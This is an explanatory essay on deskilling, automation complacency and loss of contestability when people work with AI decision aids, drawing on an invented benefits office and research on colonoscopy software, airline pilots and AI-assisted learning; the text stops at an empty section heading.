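# Deskilling, automation complacency and loss of contestability in AI-assisted decisions

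## What are the three failures, and why are they easily confused?

Many organisations now hand part of a decision to software and leave a person in charge of the result. For example, a doctor reads a scan on which a program has already marked the suspicious areas, or a loan officer confirms or overrides a computed score. This can go wrong even when the software is good. The people using the software may lose the ability to do the task without it (deskilling). They may also check its output less than its errors warrant (automation complacency). People affected by a wrong decision may have no workable way to get it changed (loss of contestability).

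The differences are easier to see in an invented benefits office that handles claims for disability support. Software reads each application and its medical evidence, then recommends granting or refusing the claim. An officer signs the decision, and the claimant gets a letter. The officer is the operator, meaning the person who uses or supervises the system. The claimant is the affected person, meaning the person the decision is about.

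Suppose the office has worked like this for five years, and one Monday the software goes down. Officers who used to decide claims from the papers alone now find the work slow. They are no longer sure how much a specialist's letter should count against a family doctor's, and two of them reach opposite answers on the same file. This is deskilling, in which a person or organisation loses the ability to do a task without the system. A recruit who joined last year struggles just as much, but has not lost the skill, because they never learned to weigh the evidence. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this failure to acquire skill from deskilling and calls it "upskilling inhibition". The veteran may need only some practice, while the recruit needs full training. The office as a whole can also lose an ability, for instance when the people who trained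 newcomers retire and nobody replaces them.

Automation complacency is monitoring or checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Suppose the software is running and misreads a scanned form, records that a claimant can walk 200 metres where she wrote 20, and recommends refusal. The officer is experienced and would spot the mistake if he opened the form, but he has forty decisions to sign before lunch and does not open it. Less checking is not always complacency, since an officer who skims recommendations that are nearly always right and easy to undo may be spending his time sensibly. Complacency also does not require an error. The officer who signed everything unread would have been just as complacent if the software had got every claim right that week.

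The claimant then receives her refusal. She knows that she cannot walk 200 metres, but the letter contains only a sentence about unmet criteria. The clerk on the telephone can see the outcome and none of the inputs. When she asks for a review, the office runs the same misread figure through the same software. She has no contestability, which is the practical ability of an affected person to have a decision re-examined and, if it is wrong, reversed. ("Loss" is a slightly loose word here, since some offices never offered a working challenge before they bought any software.)

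*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability more narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. Under this definition, the information is good enough if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that a review should follow. The recorded figure of 200 metres would meet that standard. But a claimant who has the figure and nobody to send it to still cannot contest the decision, which is a reason to prefer the broader definition in terms of practical ability.

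Contestability differs from recourse, which is advice on what the claimant could change to get a better decision next time. A letter inviting her to reapply with a new mobility assessment offers recourse. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish the two by whether the decision is presumed valid, as in recourse, or possibly incorrect, as in a challenge. If the software misread the claimant's form, advice on how to qualify next year doesn't address the error.

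| Failure | Who has the problem | How fast it develops | When it shows | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Operator or organisation | Months or years | System absent | The organisation, and the people whose cases it then delays or gets wrong |
| Automation complacency | Operator | Minutes within one sitting, or weeks of good results | System present and wrong | Usually the affected person in the case with the error |
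| Loss of contestability | Affected person | After the decision | Decision disputed | The affected person, for as long as the wrong decision stands |

Much of the trouble arises because the person who makes an error is often not the one harmed by it, as the column on harm shows. A benefits officer who skips a check saves ten minutes, and the claimant bears the consequences. A pilot is on board and so shares the danger. Office staff can also suffer when things go wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that organisations can shift the blame for a failure from themselves or the designers onto the individual overseer. When an error favours the claimant, the public loses money and the claimant has no reason to dispute the decision, so even an excellent appeals process will leave most wrong grants uncorrected.

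### One test for each

To test for deskilling, the office can switch the software off for a day and give officers old claims on which the right answer is settled. This measures unaided performance, which is how well people do the task without the system. If an officer does poorly, the office also needs to know how the same officer did before, because a veteran may have lost the skill but a recruit may never have learned it. Ordinary working days can't replace the test because they show only assisted performance, which is how well people do with the system present. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that a system may improve the joint result in the short term while weakening what the user can do alone. The office's figures could therefore improve every year while its officers' unaided performance declines, and the office might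 not notice until the software fails.

An office can test whether an officer checks the AI's recommendations by planting an error and seeing whether he catches it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls such errors "canaries" and proposes them as a check on people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. The error should be one that anyone who looks will see, such as a recommendation that contradicts the first page of the claimant's form. If the error is a subtle misreading of a rare neurological report, an officer could study the file for half an hour and still miss it because he no longer knows enough neurology. The office would then record a lack of skill as a lack of checking. The formal measures count false alarms as well as hits, because an officer who rejects every recommendation would catch every planted error.

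The test for contestability is whether a wrongly refused claimant can get the refusal reversed. The office can run it without harming a real claimant, either by submitting a mock claim or by tracing what happened to people whose refusals later turned out to be mistaken. It passes only if the refusal is reversed soon enough to help someone living on the money. A courteous explanation isn't enough, nor is a hearing that always confirms the original decision. The test doesn't measure the officers' ability or diligence, because an office with excellent officers may still ignore every complaint.

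### Too little checking and too much deference

Writers often discuss complacency and automation bias together, but the terms are useful only if they are kept distinct. Automation bias means letting a system's output, or lack of output, replace one's own weighing of the evidence. It appears in decisions and takes two forms. The officer who signs the wrong refusal commits a commission error, acting on a wrong output. Suppose the software also flags cases where stopping a payment would put a claimant in danger. If the officer closes an unflagged case although the file contains a social worker's urgent note, he commits an omission error, failing to act because the system gave no warning.

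Complacency, by contrast, concerns how much the officer checks. One could establish this from the record of which files he opened, without looking at his decisions. Checking too little can lead to deferring too much, since an officer who has not read the form has no basis for questioning the recommendation. But an officer who checks can also defer too much. He might open the form, read "20 metres", look back at the word "refuse" on the screen and conclude that the claimant must be exaggerating. He has checked the form but still let the output replace his judgement. More time per file would help the officer who never opened the form but would do little for this one.

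Studies differ in how they use the terms complacency and automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, observed that researchers had typically considered the two separately, and proposed a single model to explain both. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish them by the kind of mistake the machine makes. Incorrect advice triggers automation bias, and missing advice reveals complacency. The unopened form would then count as automation bias, because the software gave wrong advice, and the missing danger flag would count as complacency. This distinction suits experimenters, who control which mistake the machine makes, but is less useful to a manager who wants to know whether the officer looked. Defining complacency by how well the operator checks, and automation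 bias by how far the operator defers to the software, avoids inferring the answer from the type of mistake and allows either type to lead to complacency or automation bias. The two still belong together when contrasted with lost skill or a missing appeal, because both involve an operator facing a system that is available but wrong, and a planted error can expose either.

### Where the confusion comes from

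Two of the three failures have been discussed together for more than forty years. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She began by arguing that designers who distrust human operators and try to automate them away still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator must then monitor the automatic system and take over, or call someone who can, when it fails.

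Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching may now handle the controls like a novice, overcorrecting and making the process swing around its target. Takeovers also usually happen when something has already gone wrong, so they call for more skill than normal running. People can easily retrieve their knowledge of the process only if they use it often, and they build it up only by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She was describing a failure to acquire skill, long before the problem had its current names.

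Monitoring is a separate problem. Bainbridge argued from research on vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. Operators will also monitor poorly once the automatic system has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not help, because people can copy down numbers without noticing them. The plant also installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable overall. A benefits officer who supervises software that weighs more records than he could read in a week is in the same position. He may be checking less than the stakes warrant, and the fault may lie entirely with whoever designed the job.

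Bainbridge had good reason to treat the two problems together, since an operator without skill is poor both at monitoring the system and at taking over from it. They are still different problems, and her use of the word "deskilled" complicates the distinction. She applied it to a job that automation has reduced to monitoring, with the loss of status that follows. A job can be deskilled in that sense on the day the software arrives, even though the officer who holds it has lost none of his abilities. Her paper does not cover the third failure, loss of contestability. Running a chemical plant doesn't involve decisions about individuals, so nobody has one to contest.

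The most common umbrella term, "overreliance", adds to the confusion. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a behaviour in which users rely on a language model beyond its warranted capabilities, accepting incorrect outputs or delegating inappropriately. The paper lists high-stakes errors, governance problems and deskilling among the risks of overreliance. It also distinguishes a failure of judgement in a single instance from "overdependence", a long-term habit of substituting the machine for one's own thinking, and notes that each can arise without the other. Other writers include the loss of skill in the definition. *Brainrot* (2026) defines over-reliance as excessive delegation to generative AI "at the expense of one's own capabilities", which makes it true by definition that over-reliance harms people's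 abilities. Given these different definitions, it is unsurprising that Natali and colleagues found some papers that treat over-reliance as the cause of deskilling and others that treat it as a possible result.

Broader headings also make the failures easy to confuse. Computer Weekly's account of the International AI Safety Report 2026 lists both weakened critical thinking and a tendency towards automation bias as risks to human autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues group skill loss, complacency and bias under the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer". This causal claim may well be right, but testing it requires measuring people's skill separately from their checking of the AI's output.

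"Lack of human oversight" is the vaguer diagnosis, and probably the more harmful one in practice, because it suggests an easy cure. In the benefits office, it could mean that no officer is able to judge a claim, that the officers are able but do not look, or that the claimant cannot reach anyone with the power to reverse a refusal. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when needed. Under that definition, the overseers do the monitoring and intervening, and the claimant may have no way to challenge the decision. A rule requiring a human in the process would change nothing in the office, because an officer already signs the letter. His involvement can even make the decision harder to challenge. Huang and Grote point out that where a person has the final say, someone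 challenging the decision needs to understand how that person used the machine's recommendation, as well as what the machine recommended. The claimant would have to find out about the misread 200 metres and also whether the officer looked at her form.

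## Does working with AI erode the ability to work without it?

The word "deskilling" was applied first to jobs and later to people. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American writer Harry Braverman argued that employers make labour cheaper and easier to control by dividing it up. Managers keep the planning, and workers carry out simple steps that a replacement could learn quickly. A machinist's job is deskilled in this sense when the employer introduces programmed machine tools and moves the planning to an office. Bainbridge used the word in much the same way for jobs that automation had reduced to monitoring.

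Braverman's claim is about the skill that work requires, and job descriptions and wages are evidence for it. They are poor evidence of whether people lose an ability, which can be settled only by testing them. People often do lose a skill when their job stops requiring it, because they no longer practise it at work. But a doctor may get worse at spotting tumours even though her job requires as much skill as ever, and a pilot whose job has been reduced to watching screens may keep up his flying skills by flying gliders at weekends.

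The recruit in the benefits office, unlike the veteran, has the problem that *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling". The paper also describes "mis-skilling", which means learning a system's errors. A mis-skilled doctor could seem competent until somebody checked her answers against the correct ones.

Showing that people have lost a skill requires different evidence from showing that they never learned it. Researchers may have to follow the same people for months or years to show a loss, but they can show a failure to learn in an afternoon by giving a random half of a group of beginners an AI system and then testing everyone. The randomised experiments therefore mostly concern learning, while the evidence on experienced professionals comes mainly from comparisons that are much harder to interpret.

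### Polyp detection with the software off

The most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the camera's video and marks possible polyps. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

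Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. For their main comparison, the researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the change to give the doctors time to get used to it.

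The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years' experience on average. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result. The share of men among the patients rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the rate, because doctors find adenomas in men more often.

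A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of other changes that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Doctors who examine nearly twice as many patients may hurry, and patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier ones in ways that age and sex do not capture. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, so they could not check whether the doctors had sped up. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the patients a major concern. She also finds it unclear from the paper whether all patients in the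 later group were randomly assigned to an examination without AI.

In the months after the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it switched on, which is also below the 28.4% they had found without it before. This difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the trials' control groups have already got worse through using it. The figures fit at least as well with the later patients having fewer adenomas, or the doctors having less time to find them.

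The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, though the men's drop could easily be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest. The best detectors may have had the most skill to lose, but people who score unusually high in one period also tend to score closer to the average in the next, whatever happens in between. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large falls at the best centres.

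One common objection to the study is weaker than it looks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists it among the published criticisms: neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, though both would be expected to fall if the doctors had lost skill. But adenomas per colonoscopy did fall by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the fall was not significant because this measure is noisier. Advanced adenomas stayed level, but the doctors found only about six per hundred examinations, so the study could have missed a fall of a third.

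### No lasting change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor aimed to perform at least 100 examinations without AI, then 100 with it, then 100 after the researchers had taken it away. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. Norway's endoscopy registry already collects this figure, and calculating it does not require a laboratory to identify the type of polyp.

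The experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software, 26.7% while they had it and 27.2% after they lost it. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and recorded 36.3% after they lost it. Most of the difference between their first and last figures arose because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the final phase, so their results had little weight in the total. An analysis that allows for differences between the doctors gives an odds ratio of 1.03 for the final phase compared with the period before the software, where 1 would mean no change.

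| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Unassisted examinations | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Measure | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, with the doctor estimating its size |
| Software at the time of the later test | Still in use on other days | Gone |
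| Result | 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change significant |
| Other possible explanations | Nearly twice as many examinations, different patients, regression to the mean | Ordinary learning, different patients, few late examinations by some doctors |

These results are less contradictory than they look. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 examinations per phase in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change. The experienced doctors did more than 1,000 per phase, so the absence of a clear change among them is some evidence against a change that large. But the confidence interval for their odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and 0.76 would mean a drop from about 28% to 23%. The Polish study's interval includes a fall of less than two points. If one ignores the difference in what the doctors were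 counting, a true loss of two to five points would fit both studies. The less experienced group did only 476 examinations in the final phase, too few to detect a modest change reliably.

The size of the growths that the doctors counted may matter a good deal, though. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors using detection software found extra adenomas, mainly under ten millimetres and many no larger than five. If the Polish doctors were overlooking the smallest adenomas, the Norwegian measure would largely fail to detect the same lapse.

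The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. If they didn't, there is no obvious reason it would have eroded their skill. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning. Their examinations in the final phase came on average about 17 months after those in the first, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used the software, which would have helped with most of these problems.

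A Japanese study also found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 matched examinations over three years at a centre with the software in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection without the software held steady, and doctors who had started with detection rates of 25% or more improved. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the study covered a single centre, none of the doctors were beginners, and the research team included developers of the software.

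The colonoscopy evidence is a reason for concern, but nobody has yet shown that software made these doctors worse at seeing polyps. Sánchez, who searched four databases in the summer of 2026, reached a similar conclusion about the medical evidence more generally. The findings that suggest harm come from single studies or weak designs, and they do not establish how large the harm is or how long it lasts.

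### Lost skill or less effort?

Even if the Polish fall was real and the software caused it, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI leaves clinicians less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, which describes effort more than ability. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while detection software was on. Doctors used to waiting for the software to mark a polyp may still move their eyes less when it is off.

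When they were tested, the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the software has gone. A habit of looking less carefully could disappear within days, while a lost skill should take practice to rebuild. To tell the two apart, researchers could show doctors recorded examinations, pay them for every polyp they spot and track their scores from the first case onwards. A doctor whose scores recover as soon as payment is at stake still had the skill. Switching the software off for a day in a benefits office would not distinguish habit from lost skill either, unless the officers had a reason to try.

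One experiment gives a rough idea of how much effort can matter, because participants could skip problems. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to solve 15 fraction problems online for a fixed fee. A randomly chosen group had the chatbot model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems and could get the solution by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, the people who had used the AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

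Part of this gap came from the way the researchers excluded participants. They removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which took out weak solvers in the control group but kept weak solvers who had copied the AI's answers. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used a short pretest instead and analysed data from 585 people. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping shrank to 10% against 7% and was not statistically significant.

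In both experiments, about half of the gap in solved problems corresponds to extra skipping: nine points out of 17 in the first, and three out of six in the second. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence independent of ability, but people also skip problems that they can't do. Still, hardly anyone forgets how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes. More likely, the people with the AI had missed most of the practice that the others got, and had less patience for the remaining problems. The experiment is good evidence that brief AI use can make people do worse afterwards, but weak evidence that they lost an ability they already had.

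### Which skills fade in the cockpit

Research on airline pilots, who have worked with capable automation for decades, is more informative about which skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator at a NASA research centre. The pilots flew some stretches without the autopilot, some also without the display that tells a pilot how to steer, and others without the flight computer for navigation.

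The 16 pilots' ability to read the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, although only two ever practised flying with all the aids off. They were worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the flight computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing with no significant error. Seven misjudged when to break off the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Nearly all could still operate the older radio navigation equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

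The researchers also made instruments fail without telling the pilots, and switched off the system that would normally have warned them. With one exception, every pilot remarked each time that something was wrong, but many still handled the fault badly. When the altimeter on the pilot's side lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were working. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the problem. It is worrying that pilots did worse at diagnosing these faults than at steering, because anyone who supervises automation needs to be able to diagnose them.

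Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost. They rely instead on a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their cognitive skills deteriorated. Airline pilots keep flying, and in principle they can maintain their navigation skills by following what the computer does. The simulator results give some support to this idea. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. But the study had only 16 pilots, and the correlation could also mean that less able pilots get distracted more easily.

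Hand-eye skill can fade too, though detecting it takes a fine enough measure. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand, using only the basic instruments. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots did, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or time since flight school. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier paper by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers exceeded the limits for a licence test. But the captains were also twenty years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, so the difference could not be attributed to practice alone. The 2016 study included captains and first officers from both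 kinds of fleet, and fleet still made the most difference to precision.

This does not really conflict with the finding that steering skills survive. Casner and colleagues counted only operationally significant errors, such as being more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, whereas the German researchers measured small deviations from a guide beam. A pilot can get rusty by the stricter standard and still land safely. It is less certain that flight deck automation caused the loss of skill than the subtitle of the 2016 paper suggests. Long-haul captains in the earlier experiment had made about three landings in the previous month, against nearly 17 for the short-haul first officers, so they would have been short of practice even without autopilots.

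### Skills that people never learn

Experiments with learners can avoid many of these problems, because researchers can decide at random who gets the AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran one, sponsored by the AI company Anthropic, and reported it in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 mostly junior software developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. Half the developers completed two coding tasks in Trio with an AI assistant, and the other half completed the same tasks without one. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had learned.

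The developers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. Anthropic reports that the gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code fails. Developers would need the same skill to catch an assistant's mistakes. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment measured how well developers learned a new skill, not whether they lost one they already had, because none of them had known Trio beforehand.

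Developers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the developers chose their own way of working, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) stresses, and those who asked questions may have been keener or more able. The same doubt applies to the fraction experiment, in which people who asked GPT-5 for hints later did about as well as the control group and people who asked for answers did worse. InfoQ (2026) notes that Shen and Tamkin tested the developers' understanding straight after the coding tasks and did not track longer-term skill. An hour's struggle with a new library may also matter less to someone who will use it every day for a year.

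Researchers can address self-selection by assigning participants a way of using AI. In *Borrowed or kept*, an experiment on writing and reasoning, some participants had to adopt the AI's output directly, and others had to commit to a position of their own before consulting it. Twenty minutes later, without the tool, those who had adopted its output reasoned worse than people who had never used AI, but those who had started with their own position did not. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a similar result from Bastani and colleagues (2025) in school mathematics. Unrestricted AI help during practice lowered pupils' scores when they later worked without it, and a tutor designed to guide them through the work largely avoided this harm. These experiments make it much more plausible that how people use AI affects their later ability to work without it, and that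 Shen and Tamkin's developers did not differ only in talent.

Studying with AI can even improve learners' later performance without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students with AI access during a study session later scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test taken without AI. A smaller gain remained a week later. Excluding students who broke the rules on the first test reduces the immediate gain in some analyses, to as little as 0.15 standard deviations. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, the gains went mainly to students who asked for explanations, though these students too had chosen how to use the AI.

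AI guidance can also improve physical skills. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised robot-assisted stitching of kidney wounds, some with software that showed the path an expert's instruments would take. The guided trainees still performed better than the others in sessions without the guidance. They had made every stitch themselves, which may be why the guidance did not replace practice.

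In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which some could request AI help at a high or low cost. Those offered cheap help requested it more often. Between the first and last phases, the rate at which participants earned rewards rose by 1.95 for those without access to AI, 1.66 for those offered expensive help and 1.32 for those offered cheap help. This order is consistent with help displacing practice, but the difference between cheap help and no help was only weakly significant.

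The experiments on learning therefore support a firmer conclusion than the studies of experienced professionals. People who let AI do the part of a task that teaches them tend to learn less, at least as measured by an immediate test. People who use it for explanations, or only after trying the task themselves, may learn as much or more than they would without it. The effect over a whole course of training is still unknown, because most of these experiments tested people on the same day and the longest chatbot follow-up mentioned here was one week.

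### When losing a skill does no harm

Even if AI does erode a skill, the loss may be acceptable if it makes room for something better. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that takes its title from the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call what happened there "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist who lets software spot growths might take more care to expose hidden folds of the bowel, or to judge which growths matter. The letter compares this with calculators and autopilots.

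Surgeons make a similar argument about some open operations. Keyhole surgery has replaced open gallbladder removal for most patients, so trainees see few open cases, but hardly anyone would give patients larger wounds to keep surgeons in practice. A surgeon who kept up every superseded operation would also have less time for the ones patients now need.

This is a good argument against treating every lost skill as a failure, but it needs evidence that the attention went somewhere useful, and the Polish study offers little. Detection of advanced adenomas, which matter most, stayed level while the overall detection rate fell, and Budzyń and colleagues did not measure how thoroughly the doctors exposed the bowel. The doctors may have redirected their attention or just been less attentive.

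Losing a skill matters if someone still needs it, most obviously as a fallback. A surgeon who meets heavy bleeding or confusing anatomy during a keyhole operation may have to open the patient up. That requires someone who knows how, either the same surgeon or a colleague in the hospital who can arrive in time. A clinic can postpone some examinations if its polyp-detection software breaks down, but a pilot still has to land the plane. This is one reason regulators require pilots and nuclear reactor operators to keep practising. Ordinary businesses can need a fallback too. When an accounting firm gave up a piece of software, it found that its staff could no longer do the work without it.

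People may also need a skill to check the system while it is running. They can trust a calculator without being good at long division because calculators almost never make mistakes, but polyp software does miss polyps. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that AI does little to help detect serrated polyps, which are harder to see than ordinary adenomas and can also lead to cancer. An endoscopist who looks only for the software's marks will miss the polyps that it misses. The Trio developers who scored badly on debugging would have a similar problem if the assistant's code failed.

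Training also depends on unaided skill, but this need is easier to overlook because it may not become apparent for years. An experienced endoscopist who has become worse at spotting polyps unaided may still do excellent work with the software, but she is a worse teacher for a trainee who has to learn what a polyp looks like before relying on the software's marks. Van de Sande and colleagues say that reallocation becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities needed when automation is absent, degraded or misleading. Those abilities include working without the software and checking its output, and they should also include teaching, since an institution cannot preserve an ability for long if nobody is left who can pass it on.

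Few organisations need everyone to keep every skill. A hospital may need only two surgeons who are good at a particular open operation, but every endoscopist who sometimes works without AI needs to be good at spotting abnormalities unaided. If the six-point fall in Poland was a real decline in what doctors could see or bothered to look for, patients examined without the software received worse examinations, however well the doctors did when they had it.

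## When is relying on a system without checking it a mistake?

An operator who has kept all her skills can still miss a machine's error if she does not check for it. This usually starts with a system that works well. For example, a benefits officer in his first weeks with such a system opens every form behind its recommendations and finds nothing wrong. He also has phone calls to return, and people complain when he neglects the calls but not when he leaves a form unopened. So he opens fewer forms and spends the time on calls. He hears of no problems, and the next month he opens fewer still. Without ever deciding to stop, he is opening almost none by the time the system misreads 20 metres on a form as 200.

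An officer who stops checking the software's work also stops finding errors, so the software seems to improve. He would notice little difference between perfect software and software that got every fiftieth claim wrong. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, describe complacency among clinicians as partly "learned carelessness", which is why they don't expect experts to be better protected than amateurs. Time pressure and workload make complacency worse, but attention can also drift to something trivial. Before an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, its safety driver was looking at a phone.

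### Forty people and a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they considered the first experimental evidence that relying on automation without checking it harms performance. Forty people each spent four 30-minute sessions on a desktop flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

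After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for people whose routine kept changing in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So participants missed failures when they had other things to do, even though the failures were easy enough to see and half an hour of watching did not in itself wear people out.

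People became complacent even when the system was not especially good. Detection was poor at both constant levels of reliability, including the lower one, at which the routine missed nearly half of all malfunctions. Whether reliability was steady seems to have mattered more than how high it was. People may form an impression of a system early on and revise it only when its behaviour visibly changes.

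Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains such results through attention. An operator with several jobs has to divide attention between them. Neglecting a manual job soon causes problems, since an aircraft that nobody steers drifts off course, but neglecting the automated job usually does no harm. An operator who trusts the automation therefore moves attention away from it, consciously or not, and may fail to take in a reading even when he looks at it. On this account, automation bias has partly the same cause, because the operator takes in the system's recommendation but not the evidence against it. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both beginners and experts, and report that simple practice does not overcome it, which makes it harder to fix than a lack of skill.

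*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) summarises the earlier review's findings on system design. Bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting the operator's own analysis, and when it doesn't indicate its confidence in each case. The paper also cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as reading an electrocardiogram or searching a scan for cancer. This is harder to explain by competing tasks. A radiologist with a single scan can still look mostly where the software has marked it, but reducing her other work would not help because her attention has shifted within one task.

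### What a check is worth

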